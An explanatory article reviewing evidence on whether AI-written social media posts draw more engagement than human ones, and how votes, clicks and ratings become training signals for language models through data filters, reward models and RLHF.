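# The engagement advantage of AI-generated content and its effect on human feedback used to train AI

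## How posts, votes and ratings become training signals

The engagement advantage of AI-generated content is the extra engagement that synthetic content receives over human content in a stated comparison, such as between posts by the same author, on the same topic or shown to the same audience. Engagement means recorded likes, comments, shares, clicks and viewing time. Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that an AI model generated wholly or largely. If a person wrote part of it, it is usually called AI-assisted. Researchers disagree about whether the advantage exists, and the answer may vary by platform.

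Reactions recorded on social media matter beyond it because developers also use them to train AI models. They have used votes on the discussion site Reddit to help choose which web pages a model learns from, and clicks on Facebook adverts as the reward for a model that writes adverts. If AI-written posts draw more reactions than their quality merits, and those reactions shape the next models, the distortion could reinforce itself, depending on how developers train the models.

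### Pretraining and what comes after it

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over trillions of tokens, most of them from public websites, and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. This procedure doesn't distinguish good pages from bad ones. The model is trained to imitate all the text in the collection, and a phrase that occurs a thousand times affects it more than a phrase that occurs once. Developers therefore apply a quality filter first, using a rule or classifier to decide which web text to keep.

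A pretrained model continues text and is poor at answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a fragment about plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

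That further training is called post-training. It usually begins with examples of questions and good answers, which the model learns to imitate. Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is used for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as tone or helpfulness. Judging which of two answers is better is much easier than writing a good one, so developers collect preference comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Most raters for the best-known models are paid professionals, though chat products also show ordinary users thumbs-up buttons or pairs of answers. The answer a rater prefers may still be wrong, since it only has to be better than the other one.

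RLHF is now one of several parts of post-training. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically, and they reward the model directly for correct ones. Human preference matters most where no such check exists, including for most of what people post online.

### A reward model, with numbers

Raters cannot judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people will prefer. It is typically a language model with a small addition that turns its reading of a prompt and answer into a single score, *r*. The Bradley–Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

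$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1, which is that A wins 73% of the time.

Fitting the reward model applies the formula in reverse, working out scores from raters' choices. Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 75 choose A. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater chose. If the scores are equal, that probability is one half and the average loss is 0.69. Widening the gap in A's favour to 1.10 lowers the loss to 0.56, but widening it to 2 raises the loss to 0.63, because the model then gives too low a probability to B, which 25 raters chose. The best gap is 1.10, the natural logarithm of 75/25. The calculation doesn't include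 the raters' reasons, so the result is the same whether they chose A because it was more accurate or because it opened with a compliment.

In the last step, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, measured as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output probabilities. Lambert derives the ideal result: each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward score and β is the weight of the penalty. If A and B were equally likely at the start, a β of 1 makes A three times as likely as B, the same ratio as among the raters. A β of 0.5 makes it nine times as likely, and a β of 0.1 makes it 59,049 times as likely. Real training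 stops short of this ideal but moves in the same direction, so a light penalty turns a moderate preference among raters into something the model does nearly always.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. It stands in for the raters' choices, which in turn stand in for what users would want. Click-through rate, the number of clicks on an advert divided by the number of times people saw it, is another proxy. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) explains that clicks take the place of purchases, which advertisers really care about, because purchases are so sparse that the figures are noisy. Engagement in general often serves as a proxy for quality. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement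 and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) counts reactions plus comments on LinkedIn, and cautions that a post with more of them is not necessarily better.

Here, "better" is defined by considered judgement, which is what people would endorse after reflection and with the relevant information, as opposed to what they react to. Nobody records considered judgement in bulk. Researchers can approximate it by asking people later or giving them more facts, but these methods are also proxies, and slower ones.

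The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when central banks adopted monetary statistics as targets and the statistics stopped tracking inflation. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) credits the better-known wording of Goodhart's law to Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

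*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes four ways a proxy can fail, taken from Manheim and Garrabrant, and all four are easy to picture on a social network. Likes track merit only loosely, so the most-liked post of a thousand owes part of its rank to luck (regressional). Longer posts may be more informative within the ordinary range of lengths, but not once writers stretch them for effect (extremal). Asking for comments raises the comment count without improving the post (causal). Writers who want reach will study what the platform counts and supply it (adversarial). The extremal kind is the most treacherous because a proxy can look sound when people optimize for it mildly and then fail without warning when they optimize for it hard.

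In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the true goal as the measure plus a discrepancy, and examine what happens to the goal as scores on the measure rise. Pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal in the weak form of the law and harms it in the strong form. Which form applies depends on how often very large discrepancies occur. If they are common enough, the highest scores consist mostly of discrepancy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a case with no Goodhart effect, in which the measure and the goal stay correlated under any amount of optimisation and the goal rises to its maximum. Goodhart's law therefore describes a tendency, and evidence is needed to determine whether it applies to engagement.

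### Four routes from engagement to training

Engagement can influence a model through the text developers collect, the filters they apply to it, and the preference labels they train on, or developers can use engagement directly as the reward.

Collection is the oldest of these. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, introduced WebText, the dataset used to train OpenAI's GPT-2. It included only web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's score from upvotes and downvotes. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) puts the result at about 8 million documents and describes the votes as a rough test of quality. Popularity can also affect collection without such a rule, because text that people copy and repost appears on more pages for a crawler to find.

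Votes affect more of the training data when they are used to train a filter. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), OpenAI filtered a general web crawl for GPT-3 with a classifier trained on WebText, Wikipedia and books, so Reddit votes influenced the choice among pages that no Reddit user had linked to. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for comparing training sets, uses votes more directly. Its classifier learns to distinguish ordinary web text from a set of positive examples, which includes top-scoring answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum for plain explanations, and OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the classifier scores each document by its resemblance to the positive examples, and only the top-scoring documents are kept. A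 page can therefore pass because it reads like an upvoted answer or because it reads like AI output. Votes can also serve as a simple cutoff. *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens, excludes Reddit comments with fewer than 3 votes, partly because material that starts emotionally charged arguments is more likely to score low. This cutoff is meant to remove some of the material that engagement is usually blamed for promoting.

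Votes stand in for paid raters as preference labels. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset holds 385,000 comparisons between pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a comment is preferred if it was posted later than the other and still scored higher, since earlier comments have longer to gather votes. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) instead label a comment as rewarding if its score is at least 40% of its parent comment's. They apply this rule to some 400,000 Reddit comments, fit a reward model to the labels and then train language models against it.

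The last route rewards a model for how an audience responds. Jiang and colleagues, at Meta, took pairs of Facebook adverts that differed only in their text and marked the version with the higher click-through rate as preferred. They fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to these pairs and trained an advert-writing model on its scores. They had to add a length penalty because the model tended to write too much. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger that Meta optimised for how widely and how deeply users engaged. Trained annotators' preferences supplied the main reward, but two predictions of user behaviour helped to pick the responses the model learned from: whether the user would carry on within ten minutes and whether the user would give a thumbs-up. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User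 Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a simulator on the logs of 2.5 million users to predict how a given person would react to a given item, then uses the simulator, rather than a live audience, as a source of reward.

### The argument in five premises

Engagement could distort a model through these routes, but the engagement advantage of synthetic content would do so only if five things are true.

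1. **Synthetic content gets more engagement than comparable human content.** Comparisons that hold author, topic and audience fixed would refute this if they found no gap, or a gap in favour of human work. A gap could also have another cause: Wu and colleagues point out that authors who care more about going viral may be the ones who turn to AI.

2. **The extra engagement raises the share of synthetic content in what people post and see.** The supposed mechanism is selection pressure: platforms show more of what draws reactions, and authors repeat what worked. A rising share would not prove it, since AI text is cheap and could spread even if readers were indifferent. The premise fails if synthetic content spreads just as fast where it earns no extra reactions, or if ranking systems and readers push it back down.

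3. **Engagement departs from considered judgement.** Some mismatch is close to certain. What the argument needs is a systematic one that persists among the most popular content, because that is where selection acts. If people with time and information endorsed the winners about as strongly as the reaction counts suggest, and went on doing so while authors competed for reactions, this premise would be false.

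4. **Web text and ratings inherit the departure.** A good deal stands between a popular post and a training set. Developers delete duplicates, which undoes some of the effect of copying, and they give paid raters written instructions. Many also replace human raters with AI models that do the judging, as Lambert describes. If such steps strip out what engagement put in, or if votes carry little weight in the data that developers really use, the chain breaks here.

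5. **Models trained on these data change accordingly, and their output re-enters the loop.** The cleanest test trains two models that differ only in whether engagement selected their data. No difference between them, or a difference that later training erased, would refute the first half. The second half requires output to reach later training sets, as it does when a dataset takes in the pictures that users of the image generator Midjourney chose to enlarge, an example from Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

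If an early step in the list failed, some of the later problems would remain. Faults in human votes on human posts can carry over into a filter or a reward model even when the platform has no synthetic content. If AI-written posts turned out to have no advantage, the case against training on engagement would no longer include a feedback loop through social media, but most of it would still hold.

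## Do AI-written posts get more engagement? Evidence from live platforms

An engagement advantage is a difference between two groups of posts, and it can reverse depending on which posts are grouped together. Suppose Ana has a large following and rarely uses AI, while Ben has a small one and uses it often. Ana publishes eight posts of her own, which get 200 reactions each, and two AI-written posts, which get 230 each. Ben publishes two of his own, which get 20 reactions each, and eight AI-written posts, which get 23 each. Both get 15% more reactions per post with AI. But when all twenty posts are pooled, the human-written ones average 164 reactions and the AI-written ones 64, so AI-written posts appear to get 61% fewer.

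Both calculations are correct, but they have different uses. Ana or Ben can use the within-author comparison to estimate what to expect from using AI again. The pooled comparison is closer to what a ranking system does, which is choose among posts by different people. Much of the disagreement about whether audiences reward AI content comes from studies that made different comparisons.

### A million LinkedIn posts

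The most detailed evidence comes from LinkedIn. Wu and colleagues collected 1.4 million public posts from June 2025 to February 2026 and kept those of at least 50 words, since an AI detector can't reliably classify shorter texts. That left 995,629 posts by 420,288 authors. The median post had 66 reactions and 5 comments, while the most popular 1% had at least 5,074 reactions and comments combined. To keep a few very popular posts from dominating the averages, the researchers analysed the logarithm of one plus each count, so differences can be read as approximate percentage differences.

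They gave each post an AI score with EditLens, an openly available detector that estimates on a scale from 0 to 1 how heavily an AI model wrote or edited a text. For the within-author comparison they used the 106,968 authors with at least two posts, 559,149 posts in all. In simplified form, the model is

$$\log(1 + y_{it}) = \beta \, \text{AI}_{it} + \alpha_i + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

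where $y_{it}$ is the number of reactions and comments on author $i$'s post $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever stays the same about the author, such as a famous employer or a talent for jokes, and the controls cover the month, the day of the week and the number of followers. The engagement advantage is β.

A post that scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts got 1.5% more engagement, with 1.5% more reactions and 1.9% more comments. Over the whole scale the coefficient is 0.152, or about 16% more engagement for a post scored 1 than for a post scored 0, but few authors' posts vary nearly that much. A difference of one standard deviation (0.131) goes with about 2% more engagement, which is one or two extra reactions on a typical post.

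The estimate is more than eleven times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the effect is small compared with the effects of other things authors do, such as writing longer posts. A post twice as long as the author's others gets 24% more engagement.

### Why pooled comparisons disagree

Results from the same dataset differ considerably depending on the comparison. Each figure below is the change in the logged count as the AI score rises from 0 to 1.

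| Comparison | Engagement | Reactions | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts, AI score alone | −0.123 | −0.294 | +0.970 |
| All posts, adjusting for followers, month and weekday | +0.085 | −0.057 | +0.953 |
| Same author's other posts | +0.152 | +0.146 | +0.189 |
| Same author's other posts, with equal length and links | +0.034 | +0.034 | +0.070 |

When posts are compared by AI score alone, the most AI-heavy posts get about 12% less total engagement than the least AI-heavy. They get about 25% fewer reactions but more than two and a half times as many comments. The total is still lower because a typical post has thirteen reactions for every comment.

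The pooled figures mix the effect of a post's AI score with differences between people who use AI and people who don't. Wu and colleagues ranked authors with two or more posts by their average AI score and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. The top fifth wrote less about politics (1.6% of posts against 5.9%), wrote more about employment, and included links much less often (12.3% against 33.2%). Average scores were also higher in Brazil, Pakistan and India than in the United States and Britain. These groups may have audiences that differ in size and habits, which heavily affect engagement. The within-author model estimates the differences between authors separately. It shows that authors with high average scores tend to get fewer reactions and far more comments, whatever the score of a particular post.

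Adjusting for follower count turns the pooled engagement figure positive, but the adjustment is crude because the count is missing for 63% of posts. The missing counts matter less for the within-author comparison, because most people's follower counts change little from one post to the next.

The result also depends on the method of averaging. When the adjusted pooled comparison uses raw counts, which give more weight to the most popular posts, the coefficient is 0.499, or 65% more engagement. A researcher with these posts and no within-author comparison could therefore have reported anything from 12% less engagement to 65% more.

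Requests for comments may explain some of the rise in comments. Some LinkedIn authors promise to send a document to anyone who comments with a certain word. Posts with such requests get about 60% more comments than the same author's other posts, but only 8% more reactions. The heaviest AI users make these requests in 3.4% of their posts, compared with 1.0% for the lightest. Some comments may also be automated, and any that LinkedIn fails to block count as engagement. Fortune (2026) quotes a LinkedIn executive, Hari Srinivasan, as saying that the company blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day.

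Originality.ai, a company that sells an AI detector, also compared LinkedIn posts across authors. In its study of 3,368 posts, the human-written ones got 73% more engagement on average. That result is compatible with individual authors getting more engagement on their AI-written posts, as Ana and Ben show.

### Length and links

Wu and colleagues looked for what might explain the within-author advantage and found that ten features of the posts accounted for 92.4% of it: length, links, hashtags, emoji, bulleted lines, positive or negative tone, a closing question, and requests to comment, share or follow.

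The method, mediation analysis, multiplies two estimates for each feature: how much the feature changes as the AI score rises, and how much engagement changes with the feature when the AI score and the other features stay fixed. For length, the logarithm of the word count rises by 0.291 across the full scale, or about a third more words, and each unit of log length goes with 0.31 more log engagement. The product is about 0.091, or 60% of the total advantage of 0.152. Links account for another 34%, because a post at the top of the scale is 27.5 percentage points less likely to contain a link, and posts with links get 17% less engagement. The requests and closing questions that people complain about explain only 4.8%, while formatting and tone slightly reduce the advantage. The remaining 0.012 is indistinguishable from zero, with a standard error of 0.013. For comments, the features explain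 less of the advantage, 72.4%, and a small advantage of about 5% remains.

So among posts of the same length and style by the same author, LinkedIn's readers react about equally to AI-heavy and AI-light ones. Whether that makes the advantage spurious depends on why the AI-heavy posts are longer. If AI makes it easy to write 170 words where an author would otherwise have stopped at 130, the extra length is an effect of AI, and the full 16% is the right figure. But authors may also write more, and take more care, when they have more to say. Someone announcing a new company might write a long post and ask a chatbot to polish it, then share a news article the next day with two sentences and a link. In that case the occasion explains both the AI score and the engagement, and AI may have contributed nothing. Mediation analysis can't distinguish the two cases because it assumes the direction of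 causation.

GPTZero's detector also flags longer posts as AI more often. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026), which used the company's data, found that it flagged 38% of posts between 1,000 and 2,000 characters, about twice the rate for posts in general. Part of that gap exists because LinkedIn has the most AI writing and its posts tend to be long. The rest could be because AI writes longer posts, or because the detector is more likely to flag longer text regardless of who wrote it.

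The distinction between AI authorship and the features of AI-written posts may matter less for selection pressure than it seems. If long posts without links get more reactions, authors who copy what works will produce more of them with or without AI, although AI makes the copying easier.

### Authors who raised or cut their AI use

A comparison over time could come closer to showing what happens when somebody adopts AI. Wu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each author's posting period for 44,936 authors with at least four posts. They adjusted for average engagement in each calendar week because older posts had had longer to collect reactions.

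Authors whose average score rose by at least 0.1 got 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half. Those whose score fell by at least 0.1 got 6.4% less, and those whose score barely changed got 1.9% more. Comments changed more, rising 7.9% for the first group and falling 10.7% for the second. The authors whose scores rose also wrote 6.8% more words per post, but they did not ask for comments, shares or follows more often than before.

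The figures for posting frequency are harder to interpret. Authors with rising scores posted 10.7% more often in the second half, which fits the idea that AI makes writing faster. But authors with falling scores also posted 4.5% more often, while those with steady scores posted 5.7% less often. The pattern is clearer in total words. Authors with rising scores wrote 22.8% more, while those with falling scores wrote 2.7% more, an increase that could be due to chance.

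The two groups suggest that these results reflect fluctuation in authors' scores rather than adoption of AI. The average score rose from 0.412 to 0.579 among the 6,616 risers and fell from 0.580 to 0.414 among the 6,314 fallers. A wave of adoption should have produced many more risers than fallers. We would expect groups of nearly equal size with mirrored changes if most authors had stable habits and their scores fluctuated, which they could easily do with a median of seven posts per author. If so, the analysis largely repeats the within-author comparison with posts sorted by date.

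The gain is also less robust than the loss. When the researchers included authors with only two or three posts, the risers' lead over the steady group shrank to 0.9%, which could be due to chance, while the fallers still trailed that group by 10.4%.

### What the AI score measures

All of this evidence depends on a detector, which Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) describe in *EditLens*. To build it, they started with product reviews, short stories, educational web pages and news that people wrote before large language models became widespread. They had AI models rewrite these texts under 303 instructions, from correcting mistakes to adding detail, and calculated how much each rewrite differed from the original. Then they trained a language model to predict that difference from the rewritten text alone. Three of the four authors worked at Pangram Labs, which sells AI detection.

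The best version of Thai and colleagues' detector separated human, AI-edited and AI-generated text with 90% accuracy. Wu and colleagues cite that figure, but it comes from a model with 24 billion parameters, and they used a 3-billion-parameter model compressed to save memory. Accuracy also falls somewhat on unfamiliar text. Thai and colleagues report that macro-F1, a balanced measure of accuracy, fell from 0.904 to 0.866 on business emails and to 0.850 on text from an AI model that was absent from training. The training texts included no LinkedIn posts.

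EditLens assigns each post a probability for each of four classes, numbered from 0 for human to 3 for AI-generated, and the score is the expected class divided by 3. A post that is certain to have had a moderate edit can therefore score close to 0.5, and so can a post with even odds of being entirely human or entirely AI-generated. Editing and generation may also not belong on one scale. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) measured 14 features of style in about 45,000 human and AI-generated texts and 273,420 AI-edited ones. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary and a more even spread of words than human text. Editing raised variety only a little and made the spread less even, so an edited text is not simply a weaker version of a generated one. Readers might well respond differently to edited and generated posts, and a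 single coefficient would hide the difference.

Wu and colleagues tested the detector on 109,355 LinkedIn posts from 2012 to March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It put 6.56% of them in the top class, as AI-generated, compared with 23.16% of the recent posts. If the detector still mislabels human posts as often as it did then, up to 28% of the recent posts in the top class could be human work. The old posts had an average score of 0.390, so an ordinary human-written LinkedIn post scores well above zero. The average has since risen to 0.504. This is a real shift, but at the estimated rate it corresponds to less than 2% more engagement.

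Random errors in the detector's scores would make the estimated advantage too small. Averages over several posts contain less random error, and in the comparison over time, a 0.1 rise in an author's average score was indeed associated with 3.8% more engagement, compared with 1.5% for the same difference between single posts. Systematic errors are more worrying, because if the detector gives higher scores to careful, well-organised human writing, part of the estimated advantage could come from that care rather than from AI use.

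### Other gaps in the LinkedIn data

The study is observational. An author who uses AI because a post matters may also choose a better topic and a better time to post it. The ten features also don't include whether a post had a picture or video, which can greatly affect engagement.

The sampling method could also underrepresent posts that got little or no engagement. The researchers began with a random sample of posts, then retrieved what each author had recently published, commented on or reacted to. Posts that had attracted comments or reactions therefore had more ways to enter the data, and only 1.2% of the posts in the sample had no engagement at all. If AI posts are more likely to be ignored, this dataset is poorly suited to showing it.

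The data end in February 2026. In July, LinkedIn added a button for reporting posts that seem like AI slop, a common term for low-quality AI content. According to Gillham's *LinkedIn AI Content Study* (2026), the company also says it is reducing the reach of generic, repetitive posts that look AI-generated. Any advantage AI posts had the previous winter could be smaller now, or limited to posts that don't look like AI.

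### Instagram, TikTok and the company datasets

The same kind of comparison gave the opposite result in Italy, where posts made with AI got 17% to 24% fewer interactions than traditional posts by the same authors, according to *Social network, i post creati con l'IA perdono fino al 24%* (Pace, 2026). The figures come from Kolsquare, a European influencer-marketing platform, which examined more than 87,000 posts on Instagram and TikTok from October 2025 to September 2026.

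The data comes from Kolsquare, whose business depends on brands hiring human creators. Pace also doesn't explain how the company identified AI posts, which is crucial to interpreting the result. If it relied on labels, the shortfall may partly be a reaction to them, since Sørensen reports research at Copenhagen Business School showing that people engage less with posts labelled as AI. Still, Kolsquare's and LinkedIn's findings could both be true. A polished paragraph is hard to recognise as AI, and LinkedIn readers come partly for information. An influencer's audience follows a person, and an artificial face or voice is easier to notice and more disappointing.

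Buffer, which sells software for scheduling posts, found an advantage for AI two years earlier (Buffer, 2024). Its analysis of 1.2 million posts compared those made with its own AI assistant to those made without it, for about 15,000 users who had published both kinds. The median engagement rate was 5.87% with the assistant and 4.82% without. The gap ranged from 11.11% versus 5.56% on Threads to 6.85% versus 6.22% on LinkedIn. The analysis did not include Instagram, and each platform calculates the rate differently.

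Unlike later studies, Buffer knew when someone had used its assistant, so it didn't need a detector. However, it counted posts as human if they were written in ChatGPT and pasted in. It also had a product to promote. Its preferred explanation, that AI helps people post more often and so gives them more chances of success, doesn't account for a higher median. Posting more makes it more likely that one post does very well, but it doesn't raise the median.

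Only one of the Instagram comparisons assigned posts to AI or human creation in advance. Fron and Fleseriu (2025), in *AI versus Human Content Creation on Instagram*, published 24 food pictures with recipes on an account with 770 followers, alternating between human and AI-generated posts. Overall performance was similar, though the human posts drew more comments, while the AI posts reached more non-followers and led to more profile visits. Because the posts alternated, the results can't be explained by AI being saved for special occasions, but twelve posts of each kind can reliably reveal only a very large difference. An advantage of 16%, or a penalty of 20%, would be hidden by the normal variation between dishes.

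Other industry figures add little. *AI vs Human Content* (2026), from the marketing agency NP Digital, puts human content ahead on nearly every measure, but it rests on a survey of 100 companies. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* identified 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost nothing but AI content. Their roughly 43,000 posts drew more than 4.5 billion views, an average of over 100,000 each, so AI video can find a mass audience. Without similar human accounts for comparison, these figures can't show whether human videos would have drawn fewer views.

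### Misleading posts on X

Two studies of the social network X have found that AI images and videos get more engagement, though only among misleading posts. Both use Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections to posts and rate each other's.

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 82,076 misleading posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025, each with a correction rated as helpful. It classed 6,024 of them as containing AI-generated material, based on the corrections. On average, these had 47.8% more likes and 40.2% more impressions (times shown to a user) than the other posts. Much of that lead came from differences in topic and format. The AI posts were nearly twice as likely to be entertainment and more often had a picture or video. After adjustment for such differences and for the author's follower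 count and account age, they had 19.3% more likes, 15.9% more reposts and 12.3% more impressions.

Impressions help separate a post's appeal from its exposure. If likes rise by 19% and impressions by 12%, the AI posts get only about 6% more likes per impression. The rest of the advantage is associated with greater exposure, which may itself result from early likes. Wu and colleagues measured only reactions and comments on LinkedIn, so engagement per impression can't be calculated there.

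A later study, *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026), covers about 150,000 pairs of notes and posts, with notes up to January 2026. It counts a post as viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for that month, and divides each category's share of viral posts by its share of all posts. The ratio averaged 1.56 for AI images and 1.25 for AI videos, against 0.91 and 0.97 for real pictures and videos with a false caption. At a ratio of 1.56, AI images that made up 10% of a month's posts would make up 15.6% of its viral posts. AI images went viral mainly through likes, whereas posts with false captions prompted relatively more reposts and replies. On LinkedIn, by contrast, AI writing was most strongly associated with comments.

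These two studies overlap in their source, so they are not independent evidence. They also compare one kind of falsehood with another, and people may like a picture of an impossible event more often than a misdated old photograph because it is more entertaining. Their AI category includes only posts that somebody noticed and corrected, so it excludes AI images that fooled everyone or that nobody saw.

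### Adverts

Advertising provides cleaner tests, because a company can run several versions of an advert at once, and the click-through rate adjusts for how many people saw each one. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes a study by Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura, published in *Marketing Science*, of an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. Adverts with AI-generated backgrounds had an average click-through rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's.

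That is 51% more clicks. The system had tested images on a live audience, learned which ones drew clicks and used the results to choose better ones. A second AI system, which aimed only for attractive pictures, reached 0.78%. That was 0.20 percentage points below the first system, which led the designer by 0.33 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from optimising for clicks, and a designer with the same feedback might have improved too. Eighteen months later, without further training, the AI images got 3.38% in the busy booking season, against 3.24% for the company's current human-designed campaign. INFORMS treats this as a sign that the gains last, but the lead had shrunk from 51% to 4%.

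Another field test found no general advantage. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compared adverts made by pairs of people with adverts made by a person working with an AI agent. The adverts ran on X for 20 days and received 4.9 million impressions and 7,546 clicks. The two groups of adverts performed similarly in clicks and viewing time. An AI model rated the adverts from the human-AI teams higher for their text and likelihood of being clicked.

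## What readers prefer when authorship is hidden or disclosed

Readers may scroll past an AI-written post because they dislike the writing, or because they suspect AI wrote it, even if they like the writing. Platform data rarely separate these reasons, so either could explain Kolsquare's finding that AI posts on Instagram and TikTok got fewer interactions. Experiments can separate them because researchers control both what people read and what they believe about its author.

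### Separating the text from the label

The standard design crosses the true author with the stated author. Some participants read human text and others read AI text. Within each group, half hear that a person wrote it and half hear that an AI did, so some of them are misinformed. Suppose the average ratings out of 100 came out like this:

| | Told a person wrote it | Told an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
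| Human text | 60 | 55 |
| AI text | 63 | 58 |

The AI text scores 3 points higher than the human text when both carry the same label, and labelling either text as AI lowers its score by 5 points. A researcher who labelled both truthfully would find a score of 60 for the human text and 58 for the AI text, and report that people prefer human writing. If the researcher hid who wrote each text, they would probably report the opposite. This difference in method alone could explain many of the contradictory headlines about AI writing.

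Most everyday reading comes with no authorship label, and none of the four cells matches that situation exactly. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 647 people, suggests that it resembles the left-hand column. Readers did not suspect AI use unless someone disclosed it, and without disclosure they formed overly positive impressions of the senders. Blind comparisons are therefore a reasonable guide to how people respond to undisclosed AI text, at least while suspicion stays low.

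### Social media posts

Aldous, Salminen and colleagues, in *Understanding User Engagement with Cross-Platform Social Media Content*, took 30 videos that the news outlet AJ+ English had posted on Facebook, Instagram and X in 2023. They gave the transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-4 and had it write a new text for each video on each platform. They then showed 892 American users of the three platforms three videos each, with both the human and AI texts. The two versions of each post appeared in screenshots that differed only in wording and showed no like counts.

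On Facebook, participants preferred the AI text in 541 of 903 comparisons, or 60%. On X they preferred it in 481 of 858, or 56%, and on Instagram they showed no reliable preference. Developers use preference comparisons of this form to train reward models. The Facebook result corresponds to a score 0.40 higher for the AI text under the Bradley–Terry formula.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to read, like, comment on or share each post, and to watch the video. On Facebook, the AI texts scored slightly higher on all five. The effect size *r*, which is the test statistic divided by the square root of the number of comparisons, was 0.14 for both liking and sharing, where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium. On X, the AI texts scored reliably higher only for commenting, with an *r* of 0.075, and on Instagram they did not score reliably higher on any of the five.

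Tailoring the text to each platform may explain some of the Facebook gap. AJ+ sometimes used the same text on all three platforms, while GPT-4 had to write a separate one for each, and its Facebook texts were more descriptive. A social media editor with time to write three versions might have done better than AJ+.

*Generative AI outperforms humans in social media engagement* (2025) uses Twitter posts by Fortune 500 companies to develop a framework for why some posts draw more likes, comments and shares. The framework, called FIIT, covers four qualities of a post's language: fluency, interactivity, information and tone. In an experiment, consumers preferred posts by GPT-4. Public relations professionals who were trained in FIIT and given a financial incentive to do well still could not match the AI.

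This result makes it harder to argue that human writers fall behind only because they don't know what works or don't try. But FIIT is an explanation of why AI-optimised posts succeed, so the professionals were competing with the model in something close to its own style. They might have done better with a joke, a grievance or a piece of company gossip, which the four qualities don't obviously cover. GPT-4 also dates from 2023. Newer models write better, but readers have had three years to get used to the style, and it's hard to say which change matters more.

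### Short stories

In fiction, the results have shifted over time. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes a study by Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu, who used two versions of the same stories, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and swapped some of the labels. Their account in Down To Earth says the study had more than 2,000 participants. The AI stories were about as persuasive as the human ones but weaker at transportation, the experience of being so absorbed in a story that one stops noticing one's surroundings. Labeling a story as AI-written lowered its ratings regardless of who wrote it.

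*I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result with a larger set of stories. One hundred German students each had 50 minutes to write an entertaining story of up to 400 words, and ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, wrote stories on the same 100 topics. Each of 380 readers then read one of the 200 stories without knowing whether a student or ChatGPT had written it. Readers found the two kinds equally novel and entertaining, but the AI stories absorbed them less. The paper attributes this gap to ChatGPT's use of fewer personal pronouns, such as "I" and "she", which help to place a reader inside a character's point of view.

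By 2026 the gap in absorption had reversed in at least one study, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* reports that 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, with a true or false statement of who wrote it. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and believing that a person was the author added about 3%. If the two effects simply add up, a correctly labelled AI story would still be rated about 3% higher for quality than a correctly labelled human one.

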